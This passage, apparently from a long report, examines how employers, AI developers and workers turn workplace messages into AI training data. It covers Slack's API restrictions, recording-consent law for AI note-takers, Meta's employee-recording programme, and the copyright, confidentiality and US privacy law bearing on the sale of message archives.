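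Slack forbids apps to store or copy the results of these searches, or to train on them. The app's developer has to obey that rule after the text has left Slack. In older guidance on Copilot plugins, Microsoft similarly warns that company data might leave its service and tells administrators to check each plugin's terms. The chat vendor's promise is therefore only part of the protection, and someone at the employer also has to read the terms of the company that makes the app or plugin.

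### Slack's limits on bulk access

Slack has tightened its rules for outside apps. In December 2024, it added an explicit ban on using data from its platform to train a large language model "under any circumstances" (Slack, 2024). On 29 May 2025, it announced new API terms and much lower limits on how fast some apps could read messages. The terms applied to new apps immediately and to existing ones from 30 June, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025).

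Under Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025), an app distributed outside the company's Marketplace can request message history once a minute and receive up to 15 messages each time. That allows at most 21,600 messages a day, so copying a million would take about 46 days. Marketplace apps, which Slack reviews, kept their higher limits, and apps that a customer builds for its own use are exempt from the restriction.

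The new terms also banned bulk exports through the API and long-term copies or indexes of the data, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). This disrupted companies such as Glean, which sells AI search across a customer's workplace apps. Before the change, Glean's users could search Slack messages and map how their organisation's information fitted together, according to Thomas Morgan of the news site Salesforce Ben. In an email quoted in CX Today's *Salesforce Blocks Competitors from Using Slack Data*, Glean told customers that the limits were "hampering your ability to use your data". In October 2025, Slack (2025) added language on temporary caching and storage required by law, and clarified that the restrictions applied to third parties.

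Salesforce presented the limits as protection for customers. Slack said the limits would make it harder for unvetted apps to extract data in bulk, and that live searches avoid moving messages and their access permissions into another system. The concern is reasonable, because a company that indexes a client's Slack history holds another copy that attackers can steal. It may also keep a message after the employer has deleted the original, or show it to someone who has since lost access to the channel.

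Zeb Evans, who runs the rival workplace software company ClickUp, saw a commercial motive. In *I’m the founder of a $4 billion software unicorn*, Evans (2025) called the limits the opening shot in a battle over business data and argued that Salesforce knew they would deprive other companies' AI of useful context. Evans offered no internal evidence of Salesforce's intentions and, as a competitor, had an interest in the argument. But the rules give it some support. The ban on lasting copies applies even to apps that Slack has reviewed, so its purpose cannot be only to restrict unvetted ones. And an outside assistant can search Slack by meaning, instead of by keyword, only if the customer's plan includes Slack's own AI search. That gives customers a reason to pay Salesforce for AI even when they prefer another company's assistant.

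Both explanations are probably true. The ban on training helps the people in the messages whatever Salesforce's motives were. The ban on lasting copies also helps them, because their messages can leak from fewer places, but it makes it harder to compete with Salesforce's search. Neither ban stops the billing company from downloading its whole archive with an approved export tool and offering it to a broker.

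OpenAI had trouble getting access to Slack as well. Its engineers worked on a feature that would let ChatGPT search Slack messages and files, and some customers tested it. The Information reported that weeks before a planned March launch, managers told the engineers the integration was no longer possible and did not explain why. The episode fits the commercial explanation, since ChatGPT competes with Slack's own AI, but a dispute over security or contract terms could have had the same result. OpenAI later released a ChatGPT app for Slack, in October 2025.

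### AI note-takers and consent to recording

Meeting software can turn spoken remarks into searchable text. Otter.ai's note-taker joins a video call as an extra participant, records it and produces a transcript and summary. Granola, which also faces a lawsuit, captures the sound from the user's computer, so the others on the call see no extra participant listed. With either tool, one person can capture what everyone else on the call says.

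Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued Otter.ai in federal court in California in August 2025 over a recorded Zoom call. The proposed class action alleges that Otter records people who have not consented and uses their conversations to train its speech-recognition and other AI systems. The suit also accuses Otter of leaving its account holders to get permission from everyone else on a call. Slack's user terms assign responsibility similarly, but to an employer with a legal department, while Otter may rely on whichever colleague installed the app.

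Consent matters more for recording conversations than for most other uses of work messages because eavesdropping laws directly cover live conversations. United States federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, unless its purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. About a dozen states are stricter, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, which generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent. In California, a person can sue over an unlawfully recorded confidential call for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater.

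If the bookkeeper works in California and the billing company's manager brings an AI note-taker to their next call, the manager's consent alone is not enough. The manager can reduce the legal risk by announcing the recording at the start, since people who stay on a call after a clear notice have usually agreed to be recorded. A name such as "Otter" in the participant list is weaker notice, especially for someone who joins by phone and cannot see it.

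A note-taking company might argue that its product is only a tool, like a tape recorder brought by one participant. Courts in California have disagreed about when that argument works. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge allowed a suit over Google's AI for customer-service calls to go ahead. The judge reasoned that Google could count as an outside listener because it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, whether or not it had done so. On that reasoning, a vendor that reserves the right to train on recordings is easier to sue than one whose contract forbids this.

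Consent to a recording does not settle what happens to the transcript. If it is stored in the employer's systems, the employer can search it, keep it for years or include it in a sale. Someone who agreed to a recording so that a colleague could skip taking notes probably did not consider these uses.

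## Messages and work records supplied by current employers and workers

AI developers can also collect work records from their own staff, as Meta did in 2026. Some individual workers upload old work files for pay, and many more paste work threads into personal chatbot accounts to get help with them.

### Meta's recording of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its employees in the United States that it would install software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training. Meta announced the tool, called the Model Capability Initiative, in a memo on an internal channel of its AI unit, according to Fortune (2026). The company said its models were good at research and coding but still struggled with basic skills such as choosing from a dropdown menu.

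MCI covered contingent workers as well as full-time staff, but only on company devices. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reported that it ran in approved apps, including Gmail, Google Chat and the programming tool VS Code. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ listed Slack among the sites covered. By late May the tool was drawing on more than 200 apps and websites, according to Paul and Sterling of Reuters, who had seen internal documents.

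Keystrokes and screenshots from a chat app include messages. In a question-and-answer document for staff, Meta acknowledged that its MCI tool would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to its US personnel, wherever the sender was. A spokesperson, Dave Arnold, said the tool focused on how people use computers, not on what their screens showed. Even if that accurately describes Meta's purpose, the recordings still held the content. A keystroke log can also include a sentence that the writer deleted before sending, which would not appear in an exported chat archive.

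If the billing company used such a tool, running it on one laptop would be enough to capture the whole invoice thread. A screenshot from the engineer's computer could show the bookkeeper's complaint and the remark about the colleague's back.

Employees asked how Meta would keep their health and financial details out of the data. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that Gmail was an approved app, so anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email at work. He also said the project had passed a privacy review, and Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that a pop-up asked staff to enable the tool, but Bosworth told an employee who asked about opting out that nobody could do so on a work laptop.

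Staff feared that MCI would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. They also feared that they were training their replacements, and Meta gave them reason to worry when it announced that it would cut about 10 per cent of its workforce, two days after the first news reports about MCI. One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse MCI's log files and concluded that the tool also collected code changes, web addresses and copied text, and stored them unencrypted. She thought the data collected were enough to model how an office worker does a whole job. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the details. Paul and Sterling reported that other employees had replicated the analysis, which makes Arnold's general denial less convincing.

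Meta did not install MCI in Europe, but the tool still captured messages that European employees sent to American colleagues. Meta said it would "dissociate" the data from information identifying employees and therefore could not find or delete one person's records. Dissociation gives weak protection to someone named in the text of a message, and it also prevents that person from having the message removed. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that employees had written their chats to do their jobs, and that feeding them to an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that European employees' data were not part of the tool's primary purpose.

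More than 1,500 workers had signed a petition against MCI by early June. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Employees who handled sensitive content or had bandwidth or battery problems could apply for an exemption, according to heise online's *After protests*. Meta also said it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed. The petitioners still wanted the company to scrap the programme.

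On 18 June Meta discovered that employees across the company could open data collected through MCI. The exposed data included private conversations. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president overseeing AI research, said the company dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix failed, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. Meta suspended MCI on 22 June and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

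The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* attributes Meta's pause of the programme to a staff revolt. The security failure seems to have mattered at least as much, because two months of protest before it had produced only a pause button and some exemptions. But the protest probably influenced Meta's later position that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

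In September, MCI was still suspended and the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no further change by late October. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

Meta also had some staff create training material deliberately. It moved roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that wrote coding puzzles and other problems its models could not yet solve, and told them to join or leave the company. About six weeks later it let each of them choose, as The State of AI reported. These employees at least knew what they were producing and could keep their private conversations out of it.

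### Workplaces arranged for AI reading

Other employers change where their staff talk. An assistant that searches company messages cannot find a decision two people made in a corridor, so a company that relies on such an assistant has a reason to move discussion into written channels it can search. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information.

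Anthropic already worked largely this way in 2025. In an interview published by Salesforce, an Anthropic employee called Slack the company's "source of truth" and said it had made rapid growth possible. New colleagues unfamiliar with Slack got a crash course. Staff used Claude in Slack to summarise discussions because nobody could follow a thousand channels.

In an April 2025 memo, Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, told staff that using AI was a basic expectation and that the company would add questions about it to performance reviews. He has since described an in-house coding agent, River, that declines direct messages and asks employees to work with it in public Slack channels. He says this lets colleagues learn by watching. An employee who doesn't want the whole company to see a half-formed question has to do without the agent, and might then look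 worse in a review that covers AI use.

Slack has a commercial interest in this trend. In a paid article in Fortune, a Slack employee argued that when a company that runs on email adds AI, workers have to explain everything to it at length and it makes things up. The underlying point is reasonable, because email scatters a discussion across private mailboxes while a channel keeps it together. With the discussion in a channel, the billing company's engineer could return from a holiday and ask an AI assistant why the rounding code had changed. But moving a conversation into a channel also makes it easier for the employer to search, export and sell.

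There is little direct evidence on whether people write differently when they expect AI to read their messages. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that many people there connect ChatGPT to Slack, and that staff dislike being asked for help by a coworker's ChatGPT even when they would gladly do the same work for the coworker (quoted in Willison, 2026). This shows that employees care who is addressing them, but Brockman did not say that they had become more guarded.

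The best available comparison is an experiment that Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School described in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). Curtains hid some production lines at a mobile phone plant in China from managers' view, and output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Bernstein found that workers under observation had been hiding useful shortcuts, and that privacy let them experiment. Assembling phones is very different from writing messages, and an AI assistant is not a manager, though a manager may be able to read the same channel as the assistant.

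If office workers react in the same way, they would send the joke about sick leave from a private phone, and losing it from the company's archive might not matter. The engineer might also send her early guess about the rounding code that way, because being wrong could embarrass her. The archive would then lose the tentative reasoning that makes real messages useful for training agents.

### Contractors who upload past work

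AI developers can also get a company's records from people who used to work there. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake, the recruitment platform that later offered Jules Roscoe $1,000 a case, were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. OpenAI wanted to compare its models with human professionals on the same tasks.

Each example consisted of a request, which was what a manager or colleague had asked the contractor to do, and the finished work. OpenAI wanted the actual file, such as a document, spreadsheet or code repository, not a summary. If the billing company's engineer took such a contract, she could submit her manager's message about the invoices as the request and her repaired code as the finished work, and the manager and the bookkeeper would have supplied the request without knowing it.

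OpenAI told contractors to remove personal information and anything confidential or proprietary before uploading, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool that would help. This leaves contractors to decide what is confidential, which they are poorly placed to judge. A contractor may recognise a customer's name but not know which formula in a spreadsheet a former employer treats as a trade secret. Contractors also have a financial reason to leave in details that make their examples realistic.

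Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that contractors could breach agreements with former employers even if they had scrubbed the files, and that an AI developer could face claims for misusing trade secrets. A contractor is far less able to pay for a lawyer than the developer. She would also be easier for a former employer to sue, because the employer has her signed confidentiality agreement and may have a record of which files she downloaded.

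A contractor who refuses an assignment like this loses the fee. Typical AI trainers earn $20 to $200 an hour, according to a *60 Minutes* report cited by Token Runner, so a specialist may give up a lot of money. Someone who has just lost a job could find even the lower rate hard to turn down.

### Pasting work into personal accounts

Far more workers give AI companies messages without being asked. Employees who want help answering an awkward email can paste the whole thread into a chatbot in seconds, and they often use a personal account that their employer's contract doesn't cover.

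The *Cloud and Threat Report 2026*, from the security company Netskope, uses anonymised records from customers that agreed to take part. In the year to October 2025, 47 per cent of people who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, down from 78 per cent a year earlier. Nine per cent switched between personal and company accounts. The decline in personal account use suggests that many employees will use an approved tool if their employer provides one, though some still prefer their own.

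The 2024 *AI Adoption and Risk Report* from Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, tracked what three million workers put into AI tools. It classed 27.4 per cent of the company data they entered as sensitive, up from 10.7 per cent a year earlier. Customer support information was the largest category of sensitive data.

Both companies profit when employers worry about leaks, and both decided what counted as a risk. Their customers cared enough about data security to buy monitoring software, so employees elsewhere may use personal accounts more freely. The figures are still better than a survey in one respect, because they record what people did rather than what they would admit. Neither company's headline rate measures how often employees paste other people's messages.

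How an AI company handles a pasted thread depends partly on a setting that only the account holder controls. OpenAI uses conversations from consumer versions of ChatGPT to improve its models unless the user turns this off. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train Claude on their chats, with the switch set to "on" by default. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed, and normally for 30 days if not. On a business account, the employer makes this choice instead.

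If a manager pastes an invoice thread with a bookkeeper into a personal AI account that has training switched on, the bookkeeper's words can become training data. The manager may have chosen that setting months earlier while planning a holiday. Switching it off later protects only new chats.

### Who decided, who knew and who could refuse

| Case | Who decided | Who knew | Who could refuse without cost |
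|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recording programme | Meta's executives | US staff, and non-US staff who might write to them | At first nobody; from June, staff could pause it briefly or apply for an exemption |
| Workplaces arranged for AI reading | The employer | Staff, but not necessarily customers in shared channels | Hardly anyone, because the work happens in those channels |
| Contractor uploads | The AI developer asked and the contractor agreed | The contractor, but not necessarily the former employer or colleagues | Nobody entirely: a contractor who declined lost the fee |
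| Personal chatbot accounts | The employee who pasted the thread | Usually only that employee | The employee, who could leave the thread out or turn off training |

Letting an employee alone decide whether to share a thread gives her the most freedom, but leaves her employer and the other people in the thread with little say. A ban on personal accounts would protect them better if the employer also provided an approved assistant, since Netskope's figures suggest that many people switch to an approved assistant when they have one.

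The other people in a conversation are poorly protected in all four cases. Meta did more than most by warning employees outside the United States that MCI might capture their messages to American colleagues. But their only sure way to refuse was to stop writing to those colleagues, and Arnold mentioned no similar notice to customers or anyone else outside the company.

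## Who owns a work message

A company that sells its message archive relies on the idea that it owns the messages, and in its user terms, Slack asks each employee to acknowledge that their employer owns them. But ownership combines five separate claims, which different people can hold over the same message.

| Claim | Who usually holds it in the invoice thread | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
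| Ownership of the device or account | The billing company, which owns the laptops and controls the workspace; the platform vendor runs the servers | Open, search and export the stored copies |
| Copyright in the text | The writer's employer for messages written as part of the job; the writer for personal messages and for most contractors' messages | Allow or refuse copying of the wording |
| Trade secrecy in the content | The business whose secret it is, whoever typed it | Stop others from disclosing or using it |
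| Contractual control | Anyone who obtained a promise, such as a customer with a confidentiality clause | Sue the party that breaks the promise |
| Rights over personal data | The people the messages describe, including the colleague with the bad back | Depends heavily on the country |

US copyright law separates the first two claims. Under section 202, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, acquiring an object that contains a work does not by itself transfer the copyright. The billing company can therefore own every disk that holds a message without owning the message's copyright.

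New York courts have also held that owning a computer does not settle who owns the records on it. Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, leased a computer from the insurer Nationwide and kept personal emails and customer records on it. Nationwide ended the agreement in 2000 and took the computer back, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Thyroff sued for conversion, which means treating another person's property as one's own. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked New York's highest court whether such a claim could cover electronic data, and the New York court said it could (*Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co.*, 2007).

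*Shmueli v Corcoran Group*, an earlier ruling by a lower New York court, reached a similar result for an estate agent who kept client records on her firm's computer. She was an independent contractor and Thyroff worked under an agent's agreement, so the rulings help such workers more clearly than they help employees. A conversion claim also suits someone who has lost access to their records better than someone whose messages a company has copied and sold.

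### Copyright in employees' and contractors' messages

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a "work made for hire" to include any work an employee prepares within the scope of employment. Section 201(b) treats the employer as the author and gives it all the rights, unless both sides have expressly agreed otherwise in a signed document. If an engineer at a billing company writes a message diagnosing a rounding fault as part of her job, the company therefore owns the copyright in it as soon as she types it. If nobody publishes the message, the copyright lasts 120 years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*.

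British law has almost the same effect. Section 11(2) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes the employer the first owner of a literary work that an employee makes in the course of employment. The employer and employee can agree otherwise, and the section does not require a signed document.

Hong Kong has a similar rule but sometimes requires the employer to pay the employee. Under section 14(2) of its *Copyright Ordinance*, the employer owes an award if it exploits a work, or lets someone else do so, in a way that neither side could reasonably have contemplated when the employee made it. The two sides can contract out of this. The rule would suit the new market, since few people who wrote chat messages in 2018 could have expected their employer to sell those messages for training AI agents. Neither the US nor the British rule on employees' works includes such a payment.

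Personal messages can fall outside the employer's copyright. To decide whether a work is within the scope of employment, the U.S. Copyright Office suggests asking, among other things, whether the employee created it during authorised work time and as part of their usual tasks. If an engineer writes to a colleague about her divorce, she probably owns the copyright in that message, even if she typed it at the office on a company laptop. Many messages mix work and personal content, such as a deadline in one sentence and a sick child in the next, and no export tool can separate the two by owner.

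Other messages are too short for anyone to own. US copyright law does not protect single words and short phrases, so "fixed, thanks" has no copyright owner. An employer might claim copyright in the whole archive as a compilation, but a compilation requires an original selection or arrangement, and exporting everything involves little of either. Britain has a separate database right, but the barrister David Blunt, writing in SCL's *The New and the Old* (2013), thought a store of emails would seldom qualify as a database.

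Contractors' messages are a bigger problem for a seller. In the United States, a work by someone who is not an employee can be made for hire only if it falls into one of nine categories, such as translations, atlases and answer material for tests, and both sides sign an agreement that says so. A freelance programmer's chat messages don't fit any of these categories. The company can still obtain the copyright through a signed transfer, and careful companies include one in every contractor's agreement. Without a transfer, the company probably has implied permission to use the messages for the project, but it would be hard to argue that this permission covers a sale to an AI developer.

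The same rules apply to contractors who are paid to upload files from past jobs. If they made the files as employees, their former employer normally owns the copyright.

### Information as property: *Fairstar v Adkins*

Copyright protects the wording of a message but not the facts in it. An AI developer may care more about how the company found and repaired the fault than about how the engineer phrased her diagnosis. English courts have generally refused to treat such information as property, and the question arose over business emails in *Fairstar v Adkins*.

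Philip Adkins ran Fairstar, a Dutch company that ships drilling rigs and other heavy cargo. He worked for it through a Jersey company he controlled. Fairstar's server forwarded his incoming email to a private address and then, Fairstar said, deleted its own copy. New owners removed him after a hostile takeover in July 2012. They wanted to read his emails about a ship order that carried a cancellation charge of about $37 million, according to 5RB's *Fairstar Heavy Transport NV v Adkins*. Fairstar's contract was with the Jersey company and required disputes to go to the Dutch courts, so in England Fairstar argued that it owned the content of the emails.

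Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart considered five ways in which ownership of an email's content might work, and the bookkeeper's complaint illustrates the difficulties he found. If her firm still owned the content after she sent the email, the firm could order everyone who later received the email to delete it. If ownership passed to the recipient, the billing company could make her delete her own copy, and once the email had been forwarded several times, only the last recipient would own the content.

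Two other versions gave one side title and the other a licence to use the content for legitimate purposes. The judge thought these workable but of little value, because a court would apply much the same test as it already does for misuse of confidential information. Under the fifth version, sender and recipient would share title, so a supplier whose server had crashed might demand copies of old emails from all its customers.

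The judge ruled that Fairstar had no property in the content of the emails, but he declined to call the law settled. People who needed protection could rely on confidentiality, contract or copyright, as SCL reports.

The Court of Appeal reversed the result in 2013 without deciding whether information can be property. Lord Justice Mummery called the reference to a "proprietary right" a distraction, according to Inforrm's *Fairstar Heavy Transport NV v Adkins* (2013). Adkins had acted on Fairstar's behalf as its agent, and an agent must normally produce documents about the principal's affairs when the principal asks. This duty covered emails on his own computer and continued after he stopped being Fairstar's agent.

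Fairstar won access to the emails without proving that it owned them. The ruling offers little help to an employer that wants to sell messages. Mummery noted that Fairstar had not claimed the computer, the copyright or any confidential information, and that no third party had a competing claim. Selling an archive of messages can involve all of these claims.

A year later the Court of Appeal considered the subject again, in a case where a company wanted to keep a client's database until the client paid. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, Lord Justice Floyd said that the law treats the physical medium and the rights in information as property, but "the information itself has never been". SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* (2014) warned that a contract clause stating that results "belong" to one party may therefore be meaningless. The same objection applies to a staff policy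 that says all emails belong to the company, if the policy is meant to cover the information in them. Such a policy works better as a promise by the employee not to interfere with the company's use of that information.

The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 could reopen the question. It allows a third category of personal property in England and Wales, beyond physical things and legal claims such as debts, and leaves the courts to set its limits, according to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*. The Gazette's *What testators and executors need to know* lists email accounts and digital files among the assets the Act may affect when someone dies. But the content of an email fits the new category poorly because any number of people can hold the same email at once, which caused most of the puzzles in *Fairstar*.

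### Customers, suppliers and lawyers

The bookkeeper's employer normally owns the copyright in what she writes for work, just as the billing company owns it in its engineer's messages. English courts have also long protected letter writers. The recipient of a letter may own the paper but not the content, and Blunt cites an 1804 case for the principle that a letter carries an implied understanding that nobody will publish it without the writer's consent.

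Business customers usually have stronger protection in their contracts. A typical non-disclosure agreement lets the recipient use confidential information only for a stated purpose and share it only with people who need it for that purpose. Selling the invoice thread to an AI developer would probably break both restrictions. Removing the bookkeeper's name might not help, because the agreement protects her firm's prices as well as her identity.

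Disclosure can also end a trade secret's legal protection, which lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A sale under strict confidentiality terms may preserve that protection, but the seller then has to rely on every later holder to keep the secret, and a model trained on the messages might reproduce it for strangers. If the secret belongs to a customer, the seller may face a claim for misusing it.

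Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. It belongs to the client, so a company that is the client may give it up. Disclosing the advice to an outsider can waive the privilege, and an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand to see the advice. A company that has stopped trading has less reason to worry about future lawsuits, although its former directors might still care.

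The schedule to the draft agreement for the sale of Spirit's archive listed legal memos, litigation files and marked-up versions of past contracts, according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for $10 million* (2026). Such files can hold other companies' secrets. In 2023 United, Delta and Southwest objected that confidential information gathered for the US government's case against the JetBlue-Spirit merger might reach outsiders through a private lawsuit. A judge upheld their objections, according to Kim's *United Airlines, Others Cap Info In DOJ's JetBlue-Spirit Suit* (2023). This does not show that Spirit's archive contained any of that information, but a buyer would have reason to check.

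### Ten messages, five writers

Suppose the billing company handles the rounding fault in one email thread. The thread includes the manager, the engineer, the bookkeeper, a freelance programmer covering for the colleague on sick leave, and a lawyer from an outside firm. The freelancer never signed a copyright transfer. The customer's contract lets the billing company use the customer's confidential information only to provide the billing service. The bookkeeper does not receive messages 4 to 8, and only the manager and the lawyer see messages 7 and 8. The table applies US law.

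| Message | Who could object to its sale for training | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bookkeeper reports the wrong totals and attaches three invoices | The customer | Confidentiality clause; copyright in her wording |
| 2. The manager thanks her | Nobody | Too short for copyright, and contains no secret |
| 3. The engineer explains which code change she suspects | Nobody outside the company | Work made for hire |
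| 4. The manager jokes about the colleague's bad back | The colleague; possibly the manager | Privacy, where the law protects it; copyright, if the joke is long enough and outside the manager's job |
| 5. The engineer writes at length about her father's illness | The engineer | Copyright in a personal message; privacy |
| 6. The freelancer sends a page of analysis | The freelancer | Copyright, which the freelancer never transferred |
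| 7. The manager asks the lawyer whether other customers are owed refunds | Nobody outside the company | The company holds the privilege and would risk losing it |
| 8. The lawyer advises on refunds | The law firm | Copyright in the advice, unless its contract transfers it; the company would again risk its privilege |
| 9. The bookkeeper sends her firm's secret discount formula | The customer | Trade secrecy; confidentiality clause |
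| 10. The manager sends corrected totals and repeats the formula | The customer | Trade secrecy and the confidentiality clause, although the billing company owns the manager's wording |

Every message except 2, 3 and 7 could draw an objection from someone other than the company. With only those three, someone building practice tasks would have the engineer's suspicion but not the complaint or the corrected totals, so the thread would be almost useless for training an agent.

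The customer has the strongest objection, because the billing company made it a promise and the customer can sue if that promise is broken. The freelancer has a sound claim to own the copyright but might earn very little from it. An AI developer could argue that training on the message is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Hardly anyone registers a work email with the Copyright Office, and without early registration a US copyright owner can usually claim only actual losses and the infringer's profits. The engineer's claim to message 5 has the same weaknesses. All of them would first have to find out about the sale.

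### From owning the copy to selling it

Someone who owns a paper letter can generally sell the paper without asking the writer. An employer might say the same of its archive, but a digital sale gives the buyer a new copy, and copying protected text requires the copyright owner's permission or a legal exception. To get from "the employer owns the copy" to "the employer may sell it for training", one needs at least four more premises:

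- The employer owns the copyright in each protected message, has permission to license it, or can rely on an exception such as fair use.
- No contract with a customer, supplier, contractor or employee forbids the sale.
- The sale will not expose anyone else's secrets, and the employer accepts the risk to its own secrets and privilege.
- Privacy, employment and data protection law allow this new use of messages about people.

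The first premise usually holds for messages that employees wrote as part of their jobs. The Next Web wrote that Spirit's staff "signed employment contracts, not data licences". This is a fair complaint about consent, but an employer that already owns the copyright in a work message does not need a licence from the person who wrote it. Employees who object to a sale will usually do better to rely on the fourth premise. The second and third are more promising for customers and suppliers, because an employee's contract cannot cancel a promise the employer made to another company.

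In the August draft of its agreement with Google, Spirit guaranteed only that it owned the assets and had authority to sell them, and those guarantees ended when the sale closed. The draft disclaimed any promise that the data did not infringe others' rights. Springshot, a software company, objected that some of the data might be its intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*. If such a claim proved correct after closing, Google would have little recourse against Spirit unless it could prove fraud.

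## What United States law lets an employer do with staff messages

The United States has no general federal privacy law that protects people at work. If an employer owns the copyright in its staff's messages and has not promised to keep them secret, the remaining limits on selling them come from a 1986 statute on communications, court rulings on workplace privacy, labour law and, in California, a state privacy act. Congress and the courts made most of these rules with employers' reading of messages in mind, when hardly any employers were selling them.

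### Messages in transit

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) has separate rules for messages in transit and messages in storage. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), section 2511, makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a call, conversation or electronic message, punishable by up to five years in prison. Courts generally apply it only to capturing a message in transit. In the Third Circuit's *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co* (2003), an insurance agent sued Nationwide for searching his emails on its file server. According to the trial lawyers' group PATLA, the court ruled that Nationwide had not intercepted the emails because it did not obtain them during transmission. On that reading, an employer that exports Tuesday's messages on Friday does not intercept them.

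Recording calls or logging keystrokes comes closer to interception, but employers can usually rely on consent. Federal law generally requires consent from only one participant, though some states are stricter. *Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a survey of workplace privacy law for EPIC and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, explains that courts sometimes infer consent when an employee knows about a monitoring programme and still uses a monitored device. Knowing only that the employer can monitor them is not enough. Meta told its US staff about its recording programme in advance, which would help it argue that they consented. An American employee's consent could also cover messages a European colleague sent her.

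A second exception, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers telephone equipment that employers use in the ordinary course of business. A supervisor may listen to a call for long enough to learn whether it is personal, and must then stop. In *Arias v. Mutual Central Alarm Service, Inc.*, a federal trial court accepted that an alarm company was acting in the ordinary course of business when it recorded calls through a machine on its telephone system. A separate exception lets a communications provider's staff handle messages when necessary to run or protect the service.

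Section 2511 also forbids anyone to use or disclose the contents of a message if they know, or have reason to know, that someone intercepted it illegally. An AI developer that buys meeting recordings should therefore ask how the seller made them. If the billing company's manager had recorded the staff with a hidden microphone, the developer could break the law by training on the transcripts. An archive of ordinary stored email seldom carries this risk.

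### Messages in storage

The second part of ECPA, known as the Stored Communications Act, covers messages held on a server. Section 2701, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, forbids obtaining stored messages by entering a communications system without authorisation. A first offence carries up to five years in prison if committed for commercial gain, and up to one year in most other cases. But section 2701(c)(1) exempts conduct authorised by the service provider. The Third Circuit ruled that Nationwide's search of its agent's emails fell within this exemption because Nationwide ran the server that held them.

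An employer that accesses someone's personal account loses this protection. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a gym owner had read a former employee's personal email. A magistrate judge in the Southern District of New York concluded that this would have violated the Stored Communications Act if the employee had sued under it, and recommended excluding some or all of the emails from the case.

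Section 2702 covers disclosure, which is closer to a sale. It bars a company that provides a communication service "to the public" from knowingly revealing the contents of stored messages, with some exceptions. The rule doesn't cover an employer that runs email for its own business, as the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois held in *Andersen Consulting LLP v. UOP* (1998). UOP had hired Andersen for a computer project and given its consultants access to UOP's internal email. After the two companies sued each other, UOP and its lawyers gave Andersen's emails to the *Wall Street Journal*, which printed excerpts.

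The judge rejected Andersen's argument that UOP's system served the public because the consultants could use it to write to people outside the company. The judge read "public" to mean the community at large, and UOP had opened its system only to its staff and a hired contractor. After rejecting the federal claim, the judge dismissed Andersen's seven state-law claims without deciding them. The ruling shows that the federal statute did not forbid the disclosure, but leaves open whether something else did.

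The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the same view of section 2702 in *Carol Walker v. Brian Coffey* (2020). Pennsylvania prosecutors wanted the work emails of Carol Walker, a Pennsylvania State University employee facing forgery charges. They gave the university a subpoena too incomplete to enforce, but a university lawyer told a colleague to help them get the emails anyway. The court held that the university had acted within its rights as her employer. Walker pointed out that the university's privacy policy recognised her expectation of privacy in her emails, but this didn't help her, because section 2701 deals with unauthorised access and the university was entitled to search its own server.

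### When a vendor stores the messages

Few small companies still run their own mail or chat servers. The billing company's thread is on Slack's computers. Slack serves the public, so section 2702 bars it from giving the thread to an AI developer unless an exception applies.

The employer is in a stronger position. When an owner exports messages with a Slack-approved tool, Slack has authorised the access, which should satisfy section 2701(c)(1). An owner who bypassed Slack's conditions, perhaps by logging in with the engineer's password, would have a much weaker defence.

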